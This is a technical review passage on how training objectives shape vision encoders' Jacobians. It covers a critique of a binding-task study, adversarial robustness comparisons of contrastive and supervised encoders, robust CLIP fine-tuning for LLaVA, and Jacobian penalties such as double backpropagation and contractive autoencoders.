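A supervised loss sets a minimum on the encoder's sensitivity to anything that predicts the label. Rajput (2026) proves this in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* for a linear model with Gaussian inputs and squared error, where the label is a signal plus ρ times a second factor plus noise. The best predictor has slope ρ along the second factor. If the decoder on top of the encoder stretches distances by at most L, the encoder's slope in that direction must be at least ρ/L. With ρ = 0.3 and L = 2, that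 minimum is 0.15.

Rajput's motivating example is a chest X-ray classifier whose training images contain scanner artefacts that correlate with the diagnosis. The loss then rewards sensitivity to the artefacts, even if they don't help predict the diagnosis at another hospital. The minimum sensitivity required of the encoder is small if the decoder can be steep, only 0.003 at L = 100. The loss sets no maximum, because the decoder can discard or shrink the encoder's response in directions that don't predict the label.

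Rajput also compared training procedures on the same network architecture. A small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, had an estimated Jacobian norm of 34.6 when it learned from labels alone. The norm was 13.1 when training also passed a copy of each image with random noise added through the network. Part of this 62% reduction could come from rescaling of the embeddings.

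### Clusters and teachers

DINO, DINOv2 (a later and larger version) and SwAV compare probabilities instead of vectors, so the penalty on slopes varies between images. Suppose there are only two clusters, and a view belongs to one of them with probability p. A small change in the difference between the two scores changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, and the average penalty for disagreement between views contains the same factor. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but 0.0099 when p = 0.99. The penalty for responding to augmentations is therefore about 25 times weaker for an image assigned with p = 0.99 than for an image on the boundary between the clusters.

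DINO sharpens the teacher's output, which encourages confident cluster assignments. Within a cluster, the encoder can keep much of its sensitivity or lose it with little effect on the training loss. Between clusters, its output must change somewhere, unless the data have a gap there. This agrees with Chung and Kim's view that the Jacobian of such encoders is loosely constrained, but it gives no reason to expect a high or low JER.

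### Reconstruction

Reconstruction pushes in the opposite direction from alignment, because an encoder that ignores a change cannot help a decoder reproduce it. Rafae and Landwehr (2026), in *NAE*, work out the effect for an autoencoder, a network whose decoder rebuilds the encoder's input. Let J be the encoder's Jacobian and G the decoder's. If training adds small noise of variance σ² to every input coordinate and asks for the noisy input back, the expected loss is approximately

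‖x − x̂‖² + σ²‖I − GJ‖_F²

where x̂ is the reconstruction of the clean input. The second term pushes the product GJ towards the identity, so a small change to the input should reappear unchanged in the output. With noise in only some directions, the pressure applies only to those.

An encoder with fewer outputs than inputs cannot satisfy this fully. If an autoencoder compressed 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 numbers, GJ could preserve at most 2,048 directions, so at least 98.6% of the noise variance would be lost whatever the weights.

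The reconstruction loss constrains the product of the encoder and decoder Jacobians, but it does not determine the encoder's Jacobian. An encoder with Jacobian diag(1.4, 0.2) and a decoder with Jacobian diag(0.71, 5) reproduce small changes about as well as two networks with Jacobian diag(1, 1), but the encoders' JERs are 1.28 and 2. Chung and Kim make the same point about masked autoencoders, and their argument holds on this point. The decoder can undo any invertible linear change to the embedding, so reconstruction does not determine the relative sizes of the encoder's singular values.

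Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, MAE trains its decoder to reconstruct patches that the encoder never received. GJ should therefore approximate how the best prediction of the hidden patches changes with the visible ones, rather than the identity. The encoder must respond when an edge that continues into a hidden patch shifts, but it can ignore pixel noise in a visible patch, which doesn't help predict the hidden ones.

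### Captions

CLIP compares images with captions and never directly compares two views of an image. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and the loss is lowest when all their embeddings lie close to the caption's. If the encoder responds to details that the caption omits, the image embeddings spread out around the caption's and the loss rises. The encoder also has to respond to changes that would call for a different caption. Both requirements concern differences between whole photographs, and neither limits how strongly the encoder responds to a small change in pixels.

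Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*Data or Language Supervision*, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO with the same architecture, dataset and training configuration, and the two models reached similar ImageNet accuracy. CLIP's embeddings captured object categories and written text, whereas DINO's responded more to colours and styles. The objective alone can therefore change which differences between images move an embedding. But these differences are large, and the result does not show how many directions of input change account for an encoder's sensitivity at a given image.

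### The binding task

Chung and Kim chose a task that requires compositional binding, which means linking each shape in an image to its position. Without it, an encoder might register that a picture includes a circle and a square but not which is on the left.

Each trial starts with a query image of two different shapes side by side on a grey background, for instance a red circle to the left of a green square. The shapes are circles, squares and triangles, in six colours. Of the four candidate images, the correct one has the same shapes in the same positions but shares no colour with the query, such as a blue circle to the left of a yellow square. Two of the wrong candidates have the shapes swapped, and the third repeats the left shape on both sides. The encoder's answer is the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the query's. There are 500 trials, and random guessing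 would be right 25% of the time.

Across the 26 encoders, JER measured on ImageNet photographs had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, equivalent to 48% of variance explained. Two measures of global geometry, both computed from the covariance of the embeddings, had correlations of 0.10 and 0.11, or about 1% each.

The preprint lists accuracies alongside JER on images of random noise. The table shows some of the encoders that are also in the final version. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, and S, B and L stand for small, base and large.

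| Encoder | Architecture | Objective | JER on noise | Binding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | ResNet-50 | Decorrelation | 29.3 | 44.6% |
| VICReg | ResNet-50 | Decorrelation | 29.4 | 43.6% |
| SwAV | ResNet-50 | Clustering | 28.7 | 34.0% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-B | Distillation | 15.2 | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-S | Distillation | 18.2 | 27.0% |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L | Distillation | 11.9 | 23.8% |
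| DINO | ViT-B | Distillation | 24.0 | 19.6% |
| MAE | ViT-B | Reconstruction | 18.7 | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | Class labels | 7.1 | 14.6% |
| CLIP | ViT-B | Captions | 18.7 | 13.8% |

The preprint also tracks JER through the layers of four networks. In Barlow Twins it stayed high from the first block to the last. In CLIP and DINOv2 it dropped sharply between the fifth and eighth blocks, and DINOv2 briefly reached about 4 before partly recovering. In MAE it stayed high until the final projection. JER can recover because it falls even when a layer only shrinks a direction relative to others, and later layers can reverse that. They cannot restore a direction that an earlier layer has deleted. For example, diag(1, 0.1) has a JER of 1.2, and a following layer diag(0.1, 1) brings the JER of the product back to 2.

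### Architecture or objective

The three most accurate encoders are the only ResNet-50s among the 26, and the rest are vision transformers or ConvNeXts. High JER and high accuracy could both come from the ResNet architecture or from something else the three share, and the correlation of 0.69 cannot separate these explanations from an effect of the loss.

Without the three ResNets, the correlation recalculated from the published values is about 0.46 for JER on photographs and 0.06 for JER on noise. Chung and Kim do not make this calculation. The share of variance explained on photographs falls from 48% to 21%. With 23 encoders, a correlation of 0.46 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.73. This interval assumes that the encoders are independent, but they include four sizes of DINOv2 and three each of CLIP and EVA-CLIP, a related image-text model. A moderate association on photographs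 probably remains, but its size is very uncertain, and there is practically no association on noise.

For the preprint's 21 encoders, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.65 on noise, which drops to −0.03 when the ResNets are excluded. Among the transformers in the table above, DINOv2 had the lowest JERs and the highest accuracies, while DINO had the highest JER and a lower accuracy.

The preprint also appears to include an accidental control, a fourth ResNet-50 labelled SimCLR, with a JER of 28.5 and an accuracy of 31.2%. Its listed weights are the second version supplied with the PyTorch software library. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50*, these weights come from an ImageNet classifier trained on labels, with 80.9% accuracy. If Chung and Kim used the weights they list, a supervised ResNet-50 had nearly the same JER as SwAV and beat every transformer at binding.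 The supervised ConvNeXt had a JER of 7.1, near the bottom, so two networks trained on labels would lie at opposite ends of the range. The four ResNet-50s, trained with three kinds of loss, would lie within one point of each other.

The final version has no SimCLR or I-JEPA rows. Its only image-to-image contrastive encoder is MoCo v3, a vision transformer, so the comparison includes just one model trained with the family of losses that has the most theory. For I-JEPA, the preprint listed a general vision-transformer checkpoint whose name matches the supervised transformers in the final version, which suggests a similar mix-up.

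The ranking within the ResNets does not clearly favour the theory. In the final version, SwAV, which uses a clustering loss, has the highest JER. In Chung and Kim's account, clustering constrains only the directions that separate cluster centres, and decorrelation should rank highest.

Untrained networks further weaken the evidence linking JER to the loss, because their average JER of 30.9 is higher than that of any trained encoder in the table. Barlow Twins and VICReg may therefore score high because training removed less of the sensitivity in many directions that random weights already provide, rather than because their losses create it. Chung and Kim allow for both explanations when they write of objectives that "preserve or decorrelate local sensitivity", but only the second requires the loss to act on the Jacobian.

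### What the accuracies measure

Of the 26 encoders, 21 scored below chance. Random guessing over 500 trials would usually give between 21% and 29%, so the CLIP models' accuracy of roughly 13% is far too low to be explained by chance. These encoders must systematically favour something in the wrong candidates, possibly colour. The correct candidate never shares a colour with the query, but the task description leaves open whether one of the swapped candidates does. If so, an encoder that weighs colour heavily would prefer the wrong answer even if it also registered the positions. Whatever the cause, differences among accuracies between 12% and 20% reflect the strength of this preference more than they reflect binding.

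Chance is also too low a standard for an encoder that recognises shapes. An encoder that registers which shapes are present, but not their positions, can reject the candidate with a repeated shape and then choose at random among the other three, so it is right in about 33% of trials. Barlow Twins and VICReg score clearly above this level, but SwAV (34.0%) and the transformers do not.

A second task in the preprint has a similar problem. The encoder's similarity score must show whether two images with different colours have the same shapes in the same positions. Half of the pairs match. In the rest, either the two shapes are swapped or one is replaced, in roughly equal numbers. An encoder that detects every replacement but no swaps would score about 75%, and Barlow Twins, VICReg and SwAV all scored exactly 75.0%. Chung and Kim use this task as a control for how well encoders ignore colour.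 Adding it to JER raised the explained variance in binding accuracy from 43% to 74%, or to 65% when they predicted each encoder from the others. If the control mostly measures shape recognition, much of that increase reflects shape recognition too.

It is also unclear why JER should predict binding. Each shape is about 74 pixels across, so swapping two shapes or changing their colours alters thousands of pixels by amounts too large for the Jacobian to predict the encoder's response. The task also requires the embedding to change when the shapes trade places but not when their colours change, and JER would be just as high for an encoder that responded strongly to colour and weakly to position.

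The method in *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) would suit this question better. It first specifies which input changes matter, then averages over many images how well a network's noisy output would distinguish them. With equal noise on all outputs, the result depends on the pullback metric JᵀJ, which keeps the directions that JER discards. To study binding, one could compare the response to small movements of a shape with the response to small changes in its colour.

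### Controls, limitations and replication

In their preprint, Chung and Kim ruled out several simpler explanations for the correlation between JER and accuracy. The correlation was 0.48 after they controlled for the number of outputs and 0.46 after they controlled for the number of parameters, and it remained statistically significant in both cases. Repeating the measurement with five sets of noise images changed JER by about 2% or less. When they removed one encoder at a time, the correlation remained significant in 19 of 21 cases, but this check cannot detect the problem with the ResNets because the other ResNets remain whenever one is removed.

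The weak result for global geometry appears more robust. Chung and Kim had measured embeddings on photographs but Jacobians on noise images, so they recomputed three geometric measures on the noise images. The correlations with accuracy were 0.04, 0.17 and 0.30, none significant. Measures of how an embedding's nearest neighbours are arranged also failed to predict accuracy, whether they used 8, 16 or 32 neighbours. Replacing cosine similarity with other comparisons, based on neighbours or on the main directions of local variation, did not improve any encoder's accuracy. With so few encoders, though, a true correlation of 0.3 would often go undetected.

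Chung and Kim may have measured the Barlow Twins encoder through a random linear map. The preprint and the final version both list 1,000 outputs, but the encoder has 2,048. A loading script copyrighted by Facebook, where researchers developed the method, builds a ResNet-50 with its usual 1,000-class output layer and accepts a weight file that lacks values for some layers. If the file lacks values for the output layer, that layer keeps its random initial weights. A random linear map roughly preserves angles between embeddings, so it probably changed the results little.

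To go beyond coloured shapes, they also tested 13 variants of CLIP on SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which a model must tell a photograph's correct caption from one with altered content. All 13 learned from captions, so the test can show whether JER tracks composition among similar encoders, but not whether differences in the loss cause differences in JER.

Chung and Kim write that JER is not a universal measure of quality, that their theory covers only small changes around an input, and that the weak correlations do not make global geometry irrelevant. Because they deliberately used no trained classifier to read out the positions, an encoder can fail their task even if its embedding contains the positions in a form that cosine similarity misses. DINOv2 and MAE often gave both the correct and incorrect candidates similarities above 0.97, so a small but consistent difference between the candidates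 could easily be lost among larger effects of colour.

No independent replication appears to have been published by December 2026. In the most informative one, researchers would train a single architecture on a single dataset, separately with each objective. Liu and colleagues did this for CLIP and DINO and analysed the embeddings. Rajput did it for several supervised procedures and measured the Jacobian's norm. Adding JER and a binding task with balanced colours to either design would show how much of the difference between Barlow Twins and CLIP comes from the loss.

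## Adversarial sensitivity of learned representations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to do as much damage as possible. When a classifier sits on top of the encoder, the damage is a wrong prediction, and the length of the shortest change that causes one measures how robust the model is at that image. An encoder without a classifier makes no predictions, so the damage is the distance that the embedding moves. For changes d of length at most ε, the largest such distance is

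max ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≈ εσ₁

where the approximation holds if the Jacobian J barely changes within the budget ε. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, average this maximum over a dataset and call the result the adversarial sensitivity score.

Most tests limit how much each colour value can change, rather than the total length of the change. A limit of 1/255 lets every value move by one of the 255 steps between zero and full brightness. Nobody would notice such a change, but its length can reach 1.52 over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image, and 0.22 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Testers look for the worst change with an automated search, which can miss it, so the accuracy they report is an upper bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy.

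Input changes chosen without any knowledge of the classifier can still make most of its predictions wrong. In *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024) searched only for changes that move the embedding as far as possible, with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 accuracy of linear classifiers on three DINO and DINOv2 encoders fell from 94–98% to 1–4%. When the search targeted the classifier's errors directly, accuracy was 0%.

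### The margin-over-slope bound

Suppose a linear classifier gives class k the score w_k·f(x) and correctly assigns x to class c. The distance from the embedding to the boundary between c and k is

m = (w_c − w_k)·f(x) / ‖w_c − w_k‖

A change d can turn the prediction into k only if it moves the embedding at least that far. Because the movement is d multiplied by the average Jacobian between x and x + d, its length is at most S‖d‖, where S is the largest spectral norm along that line, so

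‖d‖ ≥ m/S

Yang and colleagues prove this with S taken over a ball around the image, so the bound holds for every change that stays inside the ball. Using the nearest boundary for m makes the bound cover every wrong class.

With a margin of 0.5 and a spectral norm of 10, no change shorter than 0.05 can alter the prediction. This guarantee is weak for a 224×224-pixel image, because a change of length 0.05 spread evenly over all the colour values moves each by about a thirtieth of one brightness step. With the same margin, the spectral norm would have to stay below 0.33 to guarantee the prediction against a change of one full step in every colour value.

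A model can thus be fragile because its margins are small or its slopes are steep, and halving the margin weakens the guarantee exactly as much as doubling the slope. The margin depends on a classifier trained later, for classes that may be unknown during pretraining. Yang and colleagues therefore focus on the slope and use the bound to justify penalizing it.

The true distance can be much larger than the bound. Suppose J is diag(10, 1) everywhere and the nearest boundary lies 0.5 away along the second output. The bound is 0.05, but the shortest input change that reaches the boundary has length 0.5, because the steep direction moves the embedding parallel to the boundary. Nern and colleagues reduce this slack by replacing S‖d‖ with the embedding's largest movement within the budget. If that movement is smaller than m, the prediction cannot change. In their tests, every image that met this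 condition kept its class under the search, but so did some images that did not meet it. They also derive a bound on how much the loss can rise. For six encoder-task pairs, this bound was 12 to 55 times the measured rise.

### Contrastive and supervised encoders

In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022), Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of contrastive and supervised training. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 1,000 epochs with nearly identical augmentations and averaged the results of five runs. One method, supervised contrastive training, uses labels to treat all images of the same class as positives and images of other classes as negatives. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

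| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The self-supervised encoder was the least robust on both datasets, and its lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only a small part of the gap.

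Pretrained ImageNet models showed a similar pattern at a budget of only 0.25/255. Under AutoAttack, SimCLR kept 4.4% accuracy and a supervised ResNet-50 kept 16.2%. Among vision transformers, the contrastive method MoCo v3 kept 27.9% and a supervised model kept 47.0%. Two methods that don't use negatives, BYOL and DINO, slightly beat their supervised counterparts. BYOL kept 17.3% with a ResNet-50, and DINO kept 51.5% with a vision transformer. DINO lost this advantage at larger budgets. At 1/255, under a simpler attack, it kept 14.1% and the supervised transformer kept 27.5%.

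A model can be more accurate than another on unaltered inputs but less accurate under attack. On UCF101, a dataset of short videos of human actions, a contrastive model called TCLR scored 75.5% and a supervised model scored 59.4%. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, TCLR fell to 4.0% and the supervised model to 12.6%.

Gupta and colleagues also tested ordinary image damage such as blur and noise. On average, SimCLR lost about a third more accuracy than the supervised model. Changes in brightness and contrast were among the few exceptions, and SimCLR's augmentations include both. We would expect this pattern if alignment limits slopes mainly along the augmentation directions.

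*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi, 2023) likewise found that contrastive training without labels was the least robust method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding a supervised term to the contrastive loss improved robustness.

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one on ImageNet, using 34 tests. Averaged over the tests, MoCo v3 kept 40.5% accuracy, BYOL 38.9%, VICReg 37.0% and Barlow Twins 36.5%, all above the supervised network's 34.5%. DINO, SwAV and SimCLR scored below it.

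The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do on the networks that both tested. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255 under a single-step search and a 40-step search.

| ResNet-50 | Gupta, 1 step | Çağatan, 1 step | Gupta, 40 steps | Çağatan, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.2% | 38.8% | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| SimCLR | 24.3% | 24.3% | 10.9% | 26.8% |
| SwAV | 23.4% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 26.7% |
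| BYOL | 39.4% | 39.4% | 32.6% | 39.8% |

The single-step results are nearly the same in both studies. In both, BYOL is the most robust of the four networks, and SimCLR and SwAV are much less robust than the supervised network. In the later study, three of the four networks were slightly more accurate under the longer search than under the shorter one. An effective search should not give that result, so those figures probably overstate robustness.

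Part of the disagreement comes from the 34-test average. One of the tests changes a single pixel and left every network with at least 66% accuracy, while another reduced every network's accuracy to zero. The choice of networks also contributes. Gupta and colleagues tested MoCo v3 only as a vision transformer. Çağatan and colleagues found that MoCo v3 lost an average of 61% of its accuracy as a transformer of comparable size to a ResNet-50 and 46% as a ResNet-50, whereas DINO was more robust as a transformer. SimCLR and MoCo v3 both use InfoNCE but ranked at opposite ends among the ResNets.

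Details outside the loss formula seem to affect adversarial sensitivity. Under adversarial attack, the first version of MoCo lost 71% of its accuracy on average, the second 52% and the third 46%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the first improvement to a nonlinear projection head and much of the second to an extra prediction network and larger batches, but this is uncertain because several settings changed between versions.

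All of these differences concern very small input changes. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the 40-step search by Çağatan and colleagues reduced the accuracy of all eight ResNets to 1.2% or less.

### Small margins or steep slopes

Gupta and colleagues attribute the fragility of contrastive encoders to the uniform spread of their representations over the sphere. The loss treats photographs of two different dogs as negatives and pushes them apart, even though they share a class. Repelling these false negatives spreads each class over the sphere and brings many images close to a class boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class after supervised contrastive training, but only 1.19 times after self-supervised training.

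To test this explanation, they stopped using an image as a negative once its similarity to the anchor exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.99 to 0.7 during training. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 1/255 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, which closed about half of the gap to supervised contrastive training. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by less than one percentage point. Two earlier methods for removing false negatives did better on unaltered images, at about 95%, but reached only about 15% under AutoAttack. False negatives therefore seem to be a cause of fragility.

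It is less clear that false negatives act through the margin. Gupta and colleagues did not measure the Jacobian, and removing false negatives could also make the encoder less steep. The encoder can be nearly flat within a class unless the loss pushes similar images apart, such as two similar dogs, which requires a slope somewhere between them. The Poincaré inequality supports this explanation, since embeddings with more variance require a larger average squared slope. Uniformity could therefore weaken both parts of the bound, the margin and the slope.

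Their theoretical argument also has a gap. It treats the distance from a class's centre to its boundary as proportional to the area the class occupies on the sphere, but in 128 dimensions, halving the area of a small round patch shrinks its radius by only about 0.5%.

Other results fit the margin explanation poorly. On CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive training produced less robust encoders than ordinary training on class labels, although it is designed to pull examples of the same class together. Çağatan and colleagues measured distances between and within classes for their eight networks on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful relation to robustness. Neither group measured both margins and spectral norms on the same encoders, which would show directly how much each contributes to robustness.

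### Alignment under worst-case changes

Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each training image and then updates the network to do well on the altered image. For a contrastive loss L, the objective becomes

minimise over the weights: E[ max L(x + d) over ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

where the partner and the negatives stay as they were. If g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding, a small change d raises the loss by about gJd. The worst change of length ε raises it by ε‖gJ‖. Ordinary training lowers the loss without limiting this product, but adversarial training penalises it directly.

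A related objective instead penalises the embedding's largest movement, which to first order means penalising ε²σ₁². The penalty under random noise is small for an encoder that amplifies only one input direction, because a random step rarely points along that direction. A search for the worst change can find it, even if it points off the data manifold, where ordinary views never fall.

Even so, adversarial training limits how far the embedding moves within the perturbation budget, not the encoder's derivative. The encoder can still have small, rapid variations with steep slopes, but these move the embedding so little that they add almost nothing to either objective. They also don't change the predictions of any classifier whose margins exceed that movement.

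*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to use adversarial training in pretraining. It studies a small network on inputs that each combine a few hidden features. Some networks that minimise the ordinary supervised or contrastive loss leave classifiers trained on top of them vulnerable to adversarial input changes. If adversarial pretraining produces hidden units that each respond to a single feature, a classifier trained on top is robust without any further defence.

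Ghofrani and colleagues trace the contrastive version to RoCL, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020. RoCL needs no labels because it uses the contrastive loss to find harmful changes. It treats the altered image as another positive. ACL, from the same year, combines two contrastive losses and compares ways of choosing the pairs. AdvCL added pseudo-labels in 2021, which are class labels that an algorithm assigns without human help.

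Without adversarial training, both supervised and contrastive encoders had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With it, Gupta and colleagues measured 40.8% for RoCL and 39.8% for ACL, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.7% to about 86%. Removing false negatives raised RoCL's accuracy to 43.1% under AutoAttack and 87.9% on unaltered images, so the removal still helped when training also limited the encoder's worst-case response.

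Ghofrani and colleagues found that the internal representations of altered and unaltered images differed markedly in networks without adversarial training. After adversarial training, they were very similar, whether the network had learned from labels, contrastive pairs or both. The contrastive encoder improved most when further training used labels and adversarially altered images and updated the whole network. It then outperformed the other methods.

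An encoder whose embeddings move only slightly when images are altered protects a classifier only if those movements are smaller than the classifier's margins. Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned DINO with DeACL, a method that keeps a new encoder's embeddings close to the original's and penalises the angle between the embeddings of altered and unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91% for unaltered images and 73% for images altered to move the embedding as far as possible, but only 2% for images altered to make the classifier err. On STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, the figures were 97%, 83% and 23%. The results differ because the two kinds of alteration move the embedding in different directions. If the margin is 0.1, a movement of 0.1 straight towards the boundary changes the class, while a movement of 0.5 parallel to the boundary does not.

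### Robust image-text encoders

CLIP's image encoder matters beyond classification because other systems reuse it. LLaVA, for example, connects it to a language model that answers questions about images. The language model receives the image only through the encoder, so a change in the pixels can cause a wrong answer only by changing the encoder's output.

TeCoA was the first method to fine-tune CLIP adversarially for zero-shot use, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). Zero-shot classification compares an image's embedding with the embeddings of class names, without training on the new classes. TeCoA alters each training image to harm this comparison and then trains the encoder to match the altered image to the right name. FARE uses no text. It keeps the new encoder's embedding of the altered image close to the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered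 one:

minimise over the weights: E[ max ‖f_new(x + d) − f_original(x)‖² over ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

TeCoA and FARE constrain different parts of the encoder's Jacobian. In TeCoA, g lies in the subspace spanned by the embeddings of the training class names, so the objective does not penalise embedding changes orthogonal to that subspace or the loss of information that is irrelevant to those classes. FARE penalises changes in every direction and also preserves the original embeddings, so a language model trained on CLIP embeddings can still use them.

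In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods by retraining them on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs. They also added their own method, DAFT, which combines FARE's objective with a term that keeps the altered image closer to its own caption than to the most similar other caption. All the encoders are large vision transformers. The table gives average accuracy on 11 zero-shot classification datasets and on four sets of questions that LLaVA answered with each encoder in place of its original one.

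| Encoder | Classification, unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 21.3% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% | 48.1% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The original CLIP failed completely, and so did LLaVA when it used CLIP. Replacing only the encoder restored much of LLaVA's accuracy under attack. FARE did better than TeCoA on both measures, as their different objectives would suggest. However, training on COCO's category labels may have put TeCoA at a disadvantage, since it originally used ImageNet's 1,000 class names.

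DAFT's advantage over FARE is small, and some of it could be sampling error, since each test used 1,000 images per dataset. One ablation is also hard to explain. When Wang and colleagues compared each altered image with the least similar caption instead of the most similar one, robust classification accuracy fell to 0.2%. They reason that this caption term is too easy to satisfy and soon stops affecting training. But FARE's part of the objective should still have affected training, and using it alone gave 37.7%.

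Robustness lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. With FARE, accuracy on common objects in Caltech101 fell only from 82.7% to 80.8%, while accuracy on car models fell from 78.6% to 61.9% and on flowers from 79.6% to 55.8%. On EuroSAT, where the task is to identify which of ten types of land a satellite image shows, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 10.1%, about chance. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 45.3% to 26.4%. But on unaltered images from VizWiz, a set of questions from blind users about their own photographs, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 38.8% with the original encoder to 42.6% with FARE.

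Recent work tries to reduce these losses by changing the text and images used in training. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* replaces short class prompts with richer descriptions when it searches for harmful changes. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) matches altered web images to their captions with CLIP's original contrastive loss and adds two penalties on how far an altered image's outputs may deviate. The penalty on similarity scores improved robustness, and the penalty on embeddings improved accuracy on unaltered images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training earlier, during CLIP's pretraining, and again when LLaVA learns to follow instructions.

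### Excessive invariance

An encoder can also fail in the opposite way, when the meaning of an input changes but its embedding hardly moves. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) studied this failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* using an invertible network, whose full output contains all the information in the image. They combined the class scores of one image with the rest of the output for another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. The paper attributes this failure partly to the usual classification loss, which does little to make a network use further evidence once a few features predict the label.

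Losses on pairs can have the same effect, because they can lead an encoder to ignore whatever varies most between paired inputs, regardless of what it means. Colour distortion, for example, trains the encoder to ignore colour, even if a later task is to distinguish flowers that differ mainly in colour.

Requiring too much robustness makes this failure unavoidable. Suppose x and y are images of different classes at distance D, and the classifier must keep its prediction for every change of length up to r around each of them. If r is larger than D/2, the classifier would have to assign the image halfway between them to both classes. To separate x and y with a margin of 0.5 on each side of the boundary, the encoder must also place their embeddings at least 1 apart, so the spectral norm must reach 1/D somewhere on the line between the images. For images 0.1 apart, this is 10, the value that gave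 the weak guarantee above.

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the conflict in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by making small changes to images of handwritten digits that altered which digit human judges saw. Some of the changes were within the size limit for which a model provably kept its prediction, so the model was guaranteed to give the wrong answer. Robust CLIP encoders' losses on car models and on text in photographs may have a similar cause, since both tasks depend on small details. Fine-tuning on a comparatively small dataset could also explain these losses.

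Invariance has to be tested separately, because a search for small harmful changes cannot find it. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather and colleagues generated inputs that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen layer of a network. People often could not recognise the inputs generated for late layers, whether the network was trained with or without labels. The network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations did not fully explain how recognisable these inputs were.

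## Adding a penalty on the Jacobian

Adversarial training limits an encoder's sensitivity by searching for a harmful change to every training image, which takes several extra passes through the network at each step. Another way is to penalise the Jacobian J itself, or the weights that determine it. Training then minimises

L + λR

where L is the original loss, R measures local sensitivity and the constant λ sets how much R counts. The formula for R determines which singular values shrink, how long training takes, and whether the network can lower R without becoming any more stable.

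### From double backpropagation to random projections

Moradi, Akbarinodehi and colleagues (2025), in *DReS*, trace penalties on input gradients to double backpropagation, which Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun published in 1992. It penalises the squared length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input:

R = ‖∂L/∂x‖² = ‖gJ‖²

Here g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. Computing R takes one backward pass, and training then differentiates through that pass, which gives the method its name. R depends on only one combination of the Jacobian's rows. It is zero wherever g is zero, so an image that the network already fits perfectly adds no penalty, however sensitive the encoder is to changes in that image.

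Tangent propagation, which Patrice Simard and colleagues introduced at about the same time, penalises changes in the encoder's output along chosen input directions. If t is the direction in which the pixels change when an image rotates slightly, the penalty is R = ‖Jt‖². For the Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a unit step along (1, 0) gives a penalty of 5, and a unit step along (1, −1) gives a penalty of 1. The method needs only one Jacobian-vector product per direction, but the user has to know the directions in advance. Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020) adapted the idea to contrastive training in *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, using a penalty that limits how quickly the embedding changes with the settings of an augmentation.

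The contractive autoencoder of Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011) penalises all input directions equally, with R = ‖J‖_F². The reconstruction error counteracts the penalty in directions along which the training data vary, so the encoder keeps responding to those and loses most of its response to the rest. For a single layer of sigmoid units, the penalty has a simple formula:

R = Σ_j (h_j(1 − h_j))² ‖w_j‖²

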